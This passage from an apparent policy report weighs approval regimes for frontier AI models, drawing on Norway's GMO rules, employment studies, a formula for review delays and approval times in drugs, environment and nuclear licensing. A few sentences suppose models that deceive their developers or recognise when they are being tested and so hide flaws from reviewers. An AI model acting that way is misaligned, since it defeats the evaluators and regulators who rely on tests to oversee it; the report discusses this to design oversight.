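*Norsk og europeisk regulering av GMO* (June 2026), by Norway's biotechnology advisory council, Bioteknologirådet, reviews the country's experience with these rules. Officials can refuse an application on any of the three tests (ethics, social benefit and sustainability), but they have never used one to approve a doubtful case. The legislators of 1993 had expected that a large benefit could also excuse a small risk. In practice, Norway's agreement with the EU lets it be stricter than the EU but rarely more lenient. Something similar could happen in the United States if Congress set up a federal approval system for AI models and let states add their own social tests. California could then block a federally approved model but could not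 allow one that federal regulators had refused.

The council also found that applications often lacked the information that the tests require. Applicants replied that the questions were too general, that the answers were hard to document, and that most questions concerned harm and few concerned benefit. These applicants were describing a single plant with one or two new traits, so the developer of a general-purpose model could make the same complaints with much more justification.

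Ten of the council's 15 members voted to abolish the tests. They thought the tests made Norwegian rules unpredictable, held back research and added little to the EU's risk assessments. The other five wanted to keep them for democratic control over gene technology and to maintain consumers' trust. One of the five was Myhr, who had examined the arguments for such tests with Myskja in *Non-safety Assessments of Genome-Edited Organisms* (2020).

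Expert opinion seems to have shifted quickly. In *Gene technology in a sustainable future* (2023), the Norwegian Public Committee on Gene Technology unanimously supported the broad assessment, though it wanted to merge the three tests into one. Three of its members were among the ten who voted for abolition in 2026.

The tests' effect on the number of approvals in Norway is hard to measure. The EU has approved about 100 modified products for food and feed, and Norway has approved one. But few companies applied, Norwegian retailers and farmers did not want the products, and the broad tests do not cover processed goods such as oil and meal. Bioteknologirådet was careful not to attribute the whole difference to the tests.

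### The effect of one model on entry-level jobs

Employment is probably the social effect that people most want an assessor to forecast, and researchers have studied it more than most. Suppose that a region has 100,000 entry-level jobs in customer service, and that a company wants to release a model that handles complaints better than existing ones. With invented but fairly reasonable ranges, the assessor might estimate that employers with between 10% and 40% of those jobs will adopt the model within two years, and that they will cut between 5% and 30% of their entry-level posts:

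- Low estimate: 100,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 500 jobs lost
- High estimate: 100,000 × 0.40 × 0.30 = 12,000 jobs lost

The estimates differ by a factor of 24, although neither range looks especially wide on its own. The assessor then has to subtract the baseline. If employers would have made 80% of the same cuts with models already on sale, this release is responsible for between 100 and 2,400 of the lost jobs. Cheaper service might also lead some firms to offer more of it and hire people for the hardest cases, so the net effect on jobs could be positive.

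Better data should narrow the ranges, but researchers who look back at what has already happened still disagree. Three studies from 2026 show why:

| Study | What it found |
|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford, in a paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement* | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers |
| Banque de France, *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* | Permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount |
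| Statistics Canada, in a study reported by Head Topics | No broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring; youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI |

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things in different countries. The French results are an example. If a firm with 1,000 employees normally hires 100 people a year, 40 of them young, then hiring a quarter fewer young people means ten fewer hires and reduces its headcount by only 1%. Young applicants would notice the change well before it showed up in total headcount.

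The Canadian result illustrates a different difficulty, that of separating AI's effect on hiring from the effects of the wider economy. If youth hiring falls by 12% in exposed jobs and by 9% in jobs that AI barely touches, a weak economy or high interest rates may explain most of the fall. Only the remaining three percentage points suggest an effect of AI. A researcher who looked only at exposed jobs would attribute the full 12% to AI.

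The evidence as a whole suggests that some harm to young workers in exposed occupations is fairly likely, at least in the United States and France, but it does not help much with the decision about a single release. All three studies used years of employment records and concern AI in general, over a period in which companies released dozens of models. An assessor has no such records for a new model before its release. Afterwards, employers may use several models at once and switch between them, so it is hard to tell which model led to a particular graduate losing a job.

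Uncertainty about a model's effect on jobs weakens the case for refusing the model on those grounds, but an uncertain forecast can still be useful. If job losses are likely to be concentrated in one town or trade, the government can prepare retraining there without proving that one model is to blame. It could also require large developers to share data on which occupations use their models and for what tasks, which would improve later forecasts. Taxes and unemployment insurance deal with job losses whichever model caused them, so they are probably better tools than a veto.

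### Assessment in AI research

AI researchers have tried two ways of assessing the social impact of their own work. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering possible harms and benefits. Reviewers checked the statement, but the organisers promised not to reject a paper solely because of it. In 2021, the conference replaced the statement with a checklist that includes a question about negative social impacts.

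Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a sample of 300 statements. The statements discussed bias, privacy, labour and the environment, but varied widely in specificity. Ashurst and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all of the nearly 1,900 accepted papers. They concluded mainly that authors need proper incentives, clear guidance and open discussion of what they write. These findings are roughly what one would expect of a compulsory essay that hardly affects whether a paper is accepted. The essay takes an afternoon to write, and readers can learn something from it about how researchers think, but it gives nobody much reason to change a project.

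Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review required researchers who applied for certain AI grants to describe the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. A panel from several disciplines read the statements and could ask for changes, and the university released the money only after the researchers had completed the process. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) reported on the first year, in which the panel considered 41 proposals. In a later survey, 58% of the researchers who responded said the review had influenced their project's design, and all of them were willing to go through it again. Stanford later extended the scheme to other grant programmes.

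These results are encouraging for a cheap process, but they come from the researchers' own accounts, and there was no comparison group. A researcher may sincerely report that a conversation changed a design even if the change made little difference to anyone else. The projects were also at an early stage, when an academic can alter a plan without losing much. A company that has spent a billion dollars on a finished model has far more to lose. A government that wanted to copy Stanford's method for frontier models would do better to require the review before the main training run, and to make it a condition of something the company needs, such as a public contract or access to a public supercomputer.

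### Who speaks for the public

Supporters of broad assessment argue that a frontier model affects people who never agreed to use it. Job applicants cannot opt out of an employer's screening software, nor can teachers opt out of pupils' AI-written essays. Market demand reflects what a company's customers want, but not what these other people want. Consultation gives them a chance to object before the product becomes hard to remove.

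Existing laws differ in how much public consultation they require. Norway requires it for every application to release a modified organism. Officials must hold the consultation well before the decision and give people relevant information and "a real opportunity to make their opinions known". The EU's AI Act is much weaker. Recital 96 suggests that deployers "could" involve stakeholders in a fundamental-rights assessment, so a deployer may complete one without speaking to anyone the system will affect.

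Open consultations tend to attract people with a lot at stake. Suppose that a model costs 2,000 workers $20,000 each and saves ten million customers $10 each. The customers gain $100 million in total and the workers lose $40 million. A worker has a strong reason to attend a hearing, but few customers would give up an evening for $10. The developer may stand to earn more than either group and will send lawyers. An official who counted the responses would learn which groups were best organised, but that is a poor guide to what the public thinks or who deserves help.

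Random selection is the usual remedy. In a deliberative poll, organisers recruit a sample that resembles the population, give the participants balanced briefing material, let them question experts and discuss the issues in small groups, and survey them before and after. The results show what ordinary people think once they have had time to learn about a subject. The organisers still choose the question and the briefing material, so a company that pays for the exercise has some influence over the answer.

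In 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab organised a forum of this kind on AI agents, supported by Meta, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and other companies. Participants from the United States and India discussed how agents should behave and how much people should let them do. OpenAI ran a simpler exercise that year, without deliberation. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers and compared their preferences with its own rules for the models.

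Both exercises could help a company build a product that people like better, but neither let the public decide whether the company should release a model or gave it any power to delay a release. That is a large omission if the purpose is consent. It would be fairly easy to show a randomly chosen panel the company's safety case and the critics' objections, ask it whether the company should release the model, and require the regulator to respond publicly to its recommendation. Giving the panel a veto would be much harder to justify, because its members would not be accountable to anyone and could not reasonably take responsibility for a national economy.

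### A decision without a pass mark

The main practical objection to broad assessment is that it has no passing standard. No numerical limit could settle whether to release a model that helps dyslexic students, costs some translators their income and makes a few lonely people lonelier. Officials who disliked a company could always find a social effect to justify a refusal. In the United States, a refusal based on what the model might say to people would also raise First Amendment problems.

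Norwegian officials currently apply the tests of ethics, social benefit and sustainability separately, and failing any one can be enough for rejection. Nine of the Norwegian council's 15 members thought that, if the tests were kept, officials should weigh everything together, so that a large benefit could make up for a moderate harm. The other six preferred separate tests because a single judgment can hide a serious objection. The combined approach seems better for AI models, since nearly every model will do badly on some measure. But it gives officials even more discretion, so they should have to publish their reasons.

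A legislature could also allow refusal only for findings that it names in advance. For example, the regulator could block a model if the developer has broken labour law to build it or refuses to fix a proven pattern of illegal discrimination. Other findings would lead to conditions, such as a ban on certain uses, or to action by other parts of government. The grounds for refusal would be narrower than supporters want, but companies would know which findings could block a model.

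The EU separates decisions about the safety of genetically modified crops from decisions about their social effects. Roger's *In the Public Interest?* describes how the European Commission has always confined its own decisions on these crops to safety, while a 2015 directive lets member states opt out of growing an approved crop on social grounds. The Commission therefore does not have to settle the moral disagreements of 27 countries. This works well for crops because officials can see where they are grown. A country could use the same approach to keep a model out of its schools or courts, but it could hardly keep an open-weight model off its citizens' own computers.

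Fourie, like the AI Now Institute, objects that current policy concentrates on harm. The EU's AI Act has no mechanism for weighing a system's social benefits alongside its risks. He would instead assess whether AI increases what people can do and the opportunities open to them, using the Sustainable Development Goals as a checklist. This would correct the bias that Norwegian applicants complained of. It would also encourage companies to make promises of cures and prosperity that no one could check before release, so an assessor should probably give a promised benefit no more weight than an equally speculative harm.

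### Responsible stagnation

Some scholars think that responsible innovation is biased because it assumes that innovation should continue and addresses only how. Stevienna de Saille and Fabien Medvecky, in *Innovation for a Steady State* (2016), argued that European policy treats innovation mainly as a source of economic growth. Assessors working under such a policy can improve or delay a product, but are unlikely to conclude that society would be better off without it. De Saille and Medvecky proposed "responsible stagnation" as a legitimate outcome, in which a society decides to slow or forgo innovation in a field where the harm to people and the environment outweighs the benefits of growth. They and other colleagues developed the idea in *Responsibility Beyond Growth* (2020).

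The proposal is less extreme than the term suggests. Its supporters still welcome new ideas that improve people's lives without increasing consumption. For frontier models, it might mean accepting that current models are good enough for customer service and office work, and permitting a more powerful one only where it would meet an important need, such as treating a disease. Assessors would then treat non-release as a real alternative. American agencies must already consider taking no action, but Article 27 does not require deployers to consider any alternative.

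Critics can fairly ask whom stagnation would hurt. People with secure jobs and good doctors lose little if a new model never appears, while someone whose illness has no treatment may lose a great deal. It is also difficult to stop a general-purpose model's trivial uses and keep the important ones, because the same weights support both. A country that holds back alone may still be affected by models released elsewhere, without any control over how developers build them. These objections are weaker against slowing one kind of use, such as AI companions for children, than against halting the development of more capable models.

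Norway's experience suggests a further danger, that a society may forgo a technology without finding out what it has given up. In the 33 years after the Gene Technology Act, nobody ran a field trial of a genetically modified crop in Norway. NIBIO, a Norwegian research institute, has developed an iceberg lettuce that resists rot, but strict regulation prevented further field tests. The obstacles included both the EU's safety rules and Norway's required assessments of ethics, social benefit and sustainability. In 2025, Norway's parliament allowed officials to approve field trials without those assessments. They approved the first trial, of a blight-resistant potato, in March 2026.

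A law on frontier models could make the same exception from the start. After a safety review, a company could offer its model to a few hospitals or call centres for a limited period, and would need the social assessment only before general release. The assessor could then replace some of the forecast's guesses with evidence on errors, workloads and hiring. Trials this small would reveal less about effects that appear only when nearly everyone uses a model, such as a general loss of trust in what people read.

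## How long the rules would delay a release

A developer that needs approval has to finish gathering evidence, wait for a reviewer, answer questions, wait for the decision and, if the regulator refuses, fix the model and apply again. No government has yet applied a published safety standard to frontier models, so there is no direct record of how long this would take. But the delay can be estimated from the time each step would take, and roughly checked against records from other industries.

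### Adding up the parts

The average delay is:

delay = *e* + *q* + *r* + (*p* × *t*)

- *e* is the time spent gathering evidence that cannot overlap with development
- *q* is the time in the queue
- *r* is the length of the review
- *p* is the chance that the regulator refuses
- *t* is the time it takes to repair the model, resubmit it and get a new decision.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company needs 60 days of tests and can run half of them on unfinished versions of the model, which leaves 30 days of tests after training ends. The application then waits ten days for a reviewer. The review takes 30 days, the longest examination that the American executive order of June 2026 allows. The regulator refuses one model in five, and each refusal adds another 90 days.

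30 + 10 + 30 + (0.2 × 90) = 88 days

Four out of five models would wait 70 days and the fifth would wait 160, so a company that planned its launch around the 88-day average would always be wrong. That average also assumes that every second application succeeds. If the regulator instead refuses a fifth of applications in every round, the average rises to 92.5 days.

Only waiting caused by the rule counts as delay, so if the company would have spent 20 of the first 30 days on the same tests anyway, the average delay falls to 68 days.

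The formula works best for dangers that a developer knows how to fix. Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5 in less than three weeks, but nobody knows how long it would take to repair a model that deceives its developer. A developer might abandon such a model, and the average delay would then exclude it. A regulator could therefore report a short average delay even if many models were never released.

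### Compared with the interval between models

The research group Epoch AI lists release dates for most leading models. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and followed it with GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5, the last on 23 April 2026. The gaps between releases were 98, 28, 84 and 49 days, an average of 65. Anthropic took 73 days to go from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 and another 70 to reach 4.7.

An 88-day wait is longer than either company's usual interval between releases. OpenAI would typically finish a new model about three weeks before the regulator approved the previous one. It might then drop the older application in favor of the newer one, so the public would get fewer models, with bigger improvements between them.

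The regulator's workload depends on how often all companies combined release models. In *The Release Clock*, a personal newsletter, Segreto counted flagship releases from seven developers. They came 38 days apart on average in 2023 and 14 days apart in 2025. In the first half of 2026 there were 23, or about one every eight days. Other people might count flagships differently, but at that rate a regulator that took 40 days over each application, including time in the queue, would have about five pending at any time.

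The intervals between releases may keep shrinking. Google launched four Gemini 4 models in autumn 2026. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributes the faster schedule partly to AI systems that help design, train and debug their successors.

Since early 2024, the median model to reach the top of Epoch AI's capability index has stayed there for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. If one company delayed a leading model by 88 days and its rivals did not delay theirs, the model would probably lose its lead before anyone could buy it. The ranking would stay much the same if every company waited equally long.

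Open-weight developers are the most likely to escape the wait, because a government can do little about weights published abroad. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models, whose weights are private, by an average of four months. An 88-day delay would use up nearly three-quarters of that lead. A closed model that the regulator refused once and that waited 160 days would come out after an open-weight model of similar ability.

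Other estimates of the lag are longer:

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| UK's AI Security Institute, August 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |
| An analysis of 17 benchmarks | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| The same analysis | Private tests | 8–10 months |

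Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) is the source of the British figure, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is the source of the October one, and *How far behind are open models?* contains the analysis of benchmarks. Private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or not. An 88-day review would therefore still leave the closed models three or four months ahead at cyberattacks.

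These lags might also change under a review rule. Developers that rely on distillation can't start copying a stronger model until they have access to it, so if a regulator delayed the leading closed models, some competing open-weight models would probably be delayed too.

### A fixed lag and a slower pace

An 88-day delay does not necessarily slow AI progress. Suppose a company takes 65 days to develop each model and starts on the next as soon as it finishes the last. The table shows the day each model reaches the public.

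| Model | No rule | 88-day wait, while development continues | 88-day wait before work on the next model can start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 153 | 153 |
| 2 | 130 | 218 | 306 |
| 3 | 195 | 283 | 459 |
| 4 | 260 | 348 | 612 |

If development continues during the wait, the fourth model reaches users 88 days late, as the first did. There is one long gap between releases when the rule takes effect, and after that new models arrive as often as before. If work on each model has to wait for approval of the last, the delays add up, and the fourth model is 352 days late.

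A real rule could slow the pace of releases, rather than delay each one by a fixed amount, in several ways, the simplest of which is a growing queue. Suppose that companies submit 46 models a year, twice Segreto's count for the first half of 2026, and that the regulator can review only 40. After one year, six models are waiting, and a new application waits an extra 55 days. After two years, the extra wait is 110 days. Over time, a regulator with slightly too little capacity would therefore delay releases far more than one that is slow but keeps up.

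A rule that also requires approval for training could slow progress directly, as in the last column of the table, which shows an extreme case. *Certified Safe* would require permission to train, but a company could apply while its previous model was still in training, so it might lose little time if the regulator answered promptly.

Lost revenue could slow progress too, though this is harder to predict. Companies pay for training runs partly from sales and partly with investors' money. A company that earns less from each model may plan a smaller training run, or its investors may demand better terms, though a rich company might change nothing. The effect would be larger if competitors not subject to review took a company's customers during the wait, because those sales would be lost rather than postponed.

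Developers also learn from their users, who find mistakes and jailbreaks that testers missed. If this information arrives 88 days later, the next model may be worse or take longer to finish, though limited access during the review would provide some of it. The company's staff can keep using the new model for research in the meantime, so a rule that applies only at release is unlikely to slow development much in the way Kavukcuoglu described.

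### Waiting times in other industries

Regulators of other products have recorded review times for decades. They measure from different starting points to different end points, so their figures are not directly comparable.

| Process | What the clock covers | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| US drug development | From the start of human testing to the application, for drugs approved 2015–2022 | Median 7.2 years, or 6.0 with an expedited programme |
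| US drug review | From the application to the first approval, fiscal year 2025 | Median 12 months, or 8 for priority drugs |
| US environmental impact statements | From the notice of intent to the final statement, 2024 | Median 2.2 years |
| EU authorisation of genetically modified crops | From the application to the final decision, 1996–2015 | Mean 4.8 years |
| US licences for large new reactors | From the application to a combined construction and operating licence, issued 2012–2018 | Median a little over 8 years |

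**Drugs.** Wong, Mooghali and colleagues examined 340 approvals in *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* (2023). The median time for the trials and the agency's decision together was 8.3 years, or 7.0 with an expedited programme. The decision accounted for only about a year of the total.

Most of the trial time does not carry over to AI, because developers can run automated tests in hours. Trials with people take longer. A regulator might have to follow users for months to learn whether a chatbot makes them emotionally dependent.

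The FDA's decision on a drug application is a better comparison for the review of an AI model, because in both cases experts read a large file and argue with the company about it. The FDA's report for fiscal year 2025 gives a median time to approval of 12 months for standard drugs and eight for priority drugs, though the figures for the latest years are still estimates. These figures cover only drugs that were approved, and they include the time a company took to reapply if it had to.

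The same report gives realistic values for *p*, the chance of refusal. The agency has approved on the first attempt 76% of the priority applications and 68% of the standard ones that it received in fiscal year 2024. If frontier models failed as often, *p* would be between 0.24 and 0.32, and the average delay would rise from 88 days to between 92 and 99. Repairs could lengthen the delay more. The FDA's goal for reviewing a resubmission with significant new data is six months, according to Citeline's *User Fee Goal Dates*. With *p* at 0.32 and *t* at 180 days, the average delay would be about 128 days.

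Environmental impact statements resemble social-impact assessments more than safety tests. Their median completion time fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 in 2024, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). These times include pauses in the work, even those the applicant caused. Of 1,903 statements since 2010, agencies finished 542 within two years, but 15 took between 13 and 14 years.

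The main permitting agencies changed their procedures again in mid-2025, according to the White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026). A White House spokesperson has since said that the Interior Department's process takes "28 days at most". In *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint*, Soraghan (2026) reported evidence that some projects are moving faster. At the commission that approves gas pipelines, the time from the end of the environmental study to the decision fell from 178 days under President Biden to 102 under President Trump. But Ted Boling, a former official who spent decades on such reviews, told Soraghan that the government had not released enough solid data to show whether permitting as a whole was faster.

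**Genetically modified crops.** *Trends in Approval Times for Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States and the European Union* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2017) puts the average European approval time at 1,763 days. EU law sets a target of six months for the scientific opinion, but the clock stops whenever the European Food Safety Authority asks for more data. The political stage then adds further delay. The developer of maize 1507, the crop that Norway later banned, applied in 2001 for European farmers to be allowed to grow it. The food safety authority gave a favourable opinion in 2005, and in 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. AI models could face similar delays if ministers had to vote on each one.

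**Nuclear reactors.** Between 2012 and 2018, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued combined licences for large new reactors at eight sites. The quickest, for the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took just under four years. The slowest, for North Anna in Virginia, took more than nine, and its owner changed its choice of reactor twice in that time. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the commission to decide future applications within 18 months. Much of the delay came from reviewing earthquake risk, cooling water and other features of a particular site, which have no equivalent for a model that can run in any data centre. Regulators of frontier AI would still face the difficulty of reviewing unfamiliar designs, and frontier models change far more often than reactors.

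### AI products that reached Europe late

Several well-known AI products arrived in the European Union weeks or months after their first launch elsewhere:

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Gap | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | 21 March 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 114 days | Talks with privacy regulators |
| Meta AI | 27 September 2023 | 20 March 2025 | About 18 months | Europe's "complex regulatory system", after a dispute over privacy |
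| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | 28 October 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 154 days | Competition law |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | 9 December 2024 | 28 February 2025 | 81 days | Little explanation |

AI law could have caused little of this delay, because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, after all four products had reached Europe. Ireland's data protection regulator held up Bard because Google had not given it enough information about privacy. In 2024, the same regulator asked Meta to stop preparing to train its models on Europeans' public posts. Apple's complaint was about the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology companies to let rival products work with their own.

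A company's stated reason for a delay may not be the whole explanation. Apple was arguing with the Commission about how to apply the Act, and withholding a popular feature put pressure on the Commission. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, took the decision as an admission that the feature would harm competition. Companies also launch late in some countries because they have not finished the translations or lack the computing power to serve everyone.

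As a rough measure, these gaps still suggest that a company facing an unfamiliar legal demand in a large market often takes three to five months to satisfy it, even without a formal approval process. That is somewhat longer than the 88 days in the example. China's filing process took roughly as long, and advisers allow three to six months for it. The American holds on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, however, lasted less than three weeks.

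An average of the waiting times in the table leaves out products that never arrive, just as the FDA's medians leave out drugs it never approved. For example, when Meta published Llama 3.2 in September 2024, its licence gave people and companies based in the EU no rights to the versions that can interpret images. Meta blamed unpredictable regulation.

### How long outside evaluators get

The time developers now give outside testers is another guide to how long a review might take, though it has varied widely. Criddle, in the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), reported that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had only days with OpenAI's newer models. OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the work more efficient. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 and about four weeks with GPT-5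 that summer.

Evaluators can therefore produce a useful report in a 30-day review, but that may not be long enough to find the worst problems. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. If a regulator needed two months, the average delay in the example would rise to 118 days.

Faster computers will not necessarily shorten the delay. A hundred tasks that each take a model a day can run side by side and finish in a day, but somebody then has to read what the model did, decide whether a failure was real and think of a better test. This takes even longer if evaluators suspect that the model recognises its tests. Evaluators also often receive an early version of the model, so the developer has to repeat at least some tests on the final version, and these cannot start until development ends.

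### What lengthens or shortens the wait

The design of a rule can change the total several times over. With invented but fairly plausible figures:

| | Slow design | Earlier example | Fast design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence after training ends | 60 days | 30 days | 10 days |
| Queue | 60 days | 10 days | 2 days |
| Review | 60 days | 30 days | 20 days |
| Refusals | 0.4 × 150 = 60 days | 0.2 × 90 = 18 days | 0.1 × 40 = 4 days |
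| Average delay | 240 days | 88 days | 36 days |

A 36-day wait is about half the time between one company's model releases, while a 240-day wait is longer than nearly every estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind frontier models.

**Which updates need a review.** Fully reviewing every change to a model would overwhelm any agency. American environmental law handles a similar problem by exempting whole categories of minor action from full review. According to the Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026), 91% of federal energy actions fall into such a category, and large solar projects are more likely than small ones to get a fuller study. Agencies can also base a new study on an earlier, broader one. The report found that these "tiered" impact statements take less time than standard ones, though agencies rarely use them for clean energy.

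An AI regulator could likewise approve a model once and afterwards examine only what had changed. If one update in five needed the 88-day process and the rest needed five days' notice, the average wait would be about 22 days. But a company could divide a large change into a series of small ones to avoid the longer review, so the regulator would have to compare each version with the last one it had reviewed rather than the last one on sale.

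**Deadlines.** The FDA has target times for its reviews and met them 96% of the time in 2025, according to the regulatory-affairs publisher RAPS. The agency can extend a target by three months when a company submits a major amendment. Such extensions helped raise the median review time for standard drugs to 15 months in fiscal year 2023.

Deadlines can also hide delay or make reviews worse. Since 2023, US law has given agencies two years to finish an environmental impact statement and required them to tell Congress when they fail (Council on Environmental Quality, *Report to Congress on Missed Deadlines*). But agencies used to make companies complete months of studies before they would accept an application, and that time didn't count toward the deadline. Alex Herrgott, a former permitting official, called this a "starting block loophole" in his interview with Soraghan and said the practice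 had ended. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that medicines approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than others. FDA staff disputed the data, but the possibility is still worrying for AI because a hurried reviewer would have much less past evidence to rely on.

**What happens when the deadline passes.** Under default approval, as in American drug law from 1938 to 1962, a company may release its product if the regulator has not objected in time. This limits the delay even if the regulator never answers. But a model could be released before its review was finished, for example because a reviewer was ill. Companies would also have a reason to answer questions slowly, so the law would need to pause the deadline until they replied. Default refusal, under which a company must wait for approval, avoids these problems but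 puts no limit on the delay. A sensible compromise might be to allow limited access when the deadline passes but require approval before general release or publication of the weights.

**Staff.** In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* gives a median review time of 26.6 months before the change, 12.9 months in the two decades after it and 9.9 months from 2012 to 2022. Other reforms happened over the same period, so the fees do not explain the whole improvement. Losing staff also does not always slow reviews immediately. The agency lost many employees in 2025, but most approvals still came within the usual period, according to The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*.

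The main constraint would be staff, since AI companies could easily afford such fees. A regulator would compete with those companies for a small number of specialists, and could not hire 50 more in a month whenever several companies finished models at once. It would need spare staff in ordinary months to keep the queue short in busy ones.

**Testing in parallel.** A regulator can save time by starting its review before the application is complete. Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA sees drug trial results on roughly the same schedule as the company. For some cancer drugs, it also begins reviewing data before the company has submitted everything. Pink Sheet's *US FDA's RTOR Program Produces Approvals About One Month Sooner* found that new drugs in that programme took a median of seven months, about one month less than the usual goal for priority drugs. Different agencies can also work at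 the same time. Herrgott described a project that affected salmon, which come under two agencies because they live in both rivers and the sea. The agencies saved eight months by reviewing the effects together.

The proportional reduction in delay could be larger for frontier models. Reviewers could examine the company's security, monitoring and test plans while the model was still in training, leaving only the final tests for the end. Cyber, biological and loss-of-control specialists could then work at the same time. In the example, cutting the evidence stage from 30 days to 10 and the review from 30 to 20 would reduce the average delay from 88 days to 58.

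Skipping a step is riskier than running it alongside another. Some US agencies have sped up environmental studies by no longer asking for public comments. Boling warned that officials may then miss a problem that a judge later finds, and a judge can block the project. The formula has no term for lawsuits, so it omits the delay a company would face if a court suspended its approval.

**Provisional access.** A regulator can also let some people use a model before finishing its review. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies worked this way in practice. The review takes as long as before, but fewer people have to wait for it. If customers who account for half of a model's expected use got it after 20 days and the rest after 88, the use-weighted average wait would be 54 days. The regulator would also learn how the model behaves in real work, and the company could still withdraw it.

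Provisional access is less suitable for testing whether a model would help criminals, because the chosen users are unlikely to misuse it. It also gives those users an advantage over their competitors, and they may come to depend on a model that the regulator later refuses. A fair rule would set public conditions for joining and keep the period short. Provisional access would not work for an open-weight release, since a single early user could publish the weights.

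## What delay costs and what it buys

A delay of about three months, like the 88 days in the earlier example, may or may not be worthwhile. People go without the model's benefits during that time, but the model they eventually get may be safer. Economists who have modelled this tradeoff reach very different answers, mostly because they make different assumptions about how people learn that a technology is dangerous.

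### A break-even rule

A delay is worth having if:

fall in the chance of catastrophe × loss from a catastrophe > monthly benefit forgone × months of delay

Suppose a three-month delay in releasing a model costs users $50 billion a month, and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world economy produces in a year. These figures are invented. The delay costs $150 billion in total, so to break even it has to reduce the chance of catastrophe by 0.15 percentage points (150 billion ÷ 100 trillion), for example from 1% to 0.85%.

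| Benefit forgone each month | Delay | Loss from a catastrophe | Fall in risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 3 months | $100 trillion | 0.015 points |
| $50 billion | 3 months | $100 trillion | 0.15 points |
| $50 billion | 12 months | $100 trillion | 0.6 points |
| $50 billion | 3 months | $1 trillion | 15 points |

A delay can at most eliminate the existing risk of catastrophe. If that risk was only 0.1%, a three-month delay at $50 billion a month would not be worth the cost even if it made the model perfectly safe.

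$50 billion a month is probably too high for a single model. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI was worth about $97 billion a year to American consumers, based on how much people would need to be paid to give it up for a month. That is about $8 billion a month for all models. The estimate leaves out businesses and the rest of the world, and use has grown since. But people waiting for a new model lose only its advantage over the models they already have.

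Waiting does nothing by itself. If reviewers learn nothing and the developer changes nothing, the fall in risk is zero and any delay is a pure loss. Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe through some flaw. Reviewers would find the flaw 40% of the time, and the developer could repair 80% of the flaws they found:

1% × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 points

That is about twice the fall needed to justify the three-month delay. But if attackers could get the same help from a rival's model half the time, the fall is only 0.16 points, which is barely enough. And if the model detects that it is being tested, so that reviewers find the flaw only 10% of the time, the fall is 0.04 points, which is too little.

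The American hold on Fable 5 may have bought little safety, since weaker models could apparently do the same work.

A rule that delays every model also delays the harmless ones, and its benefits have to outweigh those losses too. If 20 models a year were each delayed three months, with the same loss from each delay, the rule would have to reduce catastrophic risk by about three percentage points a year to be justified. This estimate is too high, because rival models overlap and nobody would have used all 20, but it is still a good reason to reserve long reviews for the few models that meet a trigger.

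### Putting a value on lives

The result changes greatly if the calculation includes the value of human life. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that price, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, and the $150 billion delay would be worth its cost if it cut the chance of their deaths by one in 23,000. Applying the same value to everyone on Earth lowers the required reduction to about one in 500,000, and adding future generations lowers it further. Nobody can measure changes in risk that small, so the answer then depends on the assumptions.

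Delay can also lead to deaths that a model would have prevented. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day. If a model would end all of those deaths, a three-month delay would lead to about 15 million deaths, and it would have to reduce the chance of human extinction by about 0.19 percentage points to make up for them. This is close to the figure in dollars, but only by coincidence. No ordinary release would prevent that many deaths. If delaying one model set medicine back by a day, the delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 0.002 percentage points.

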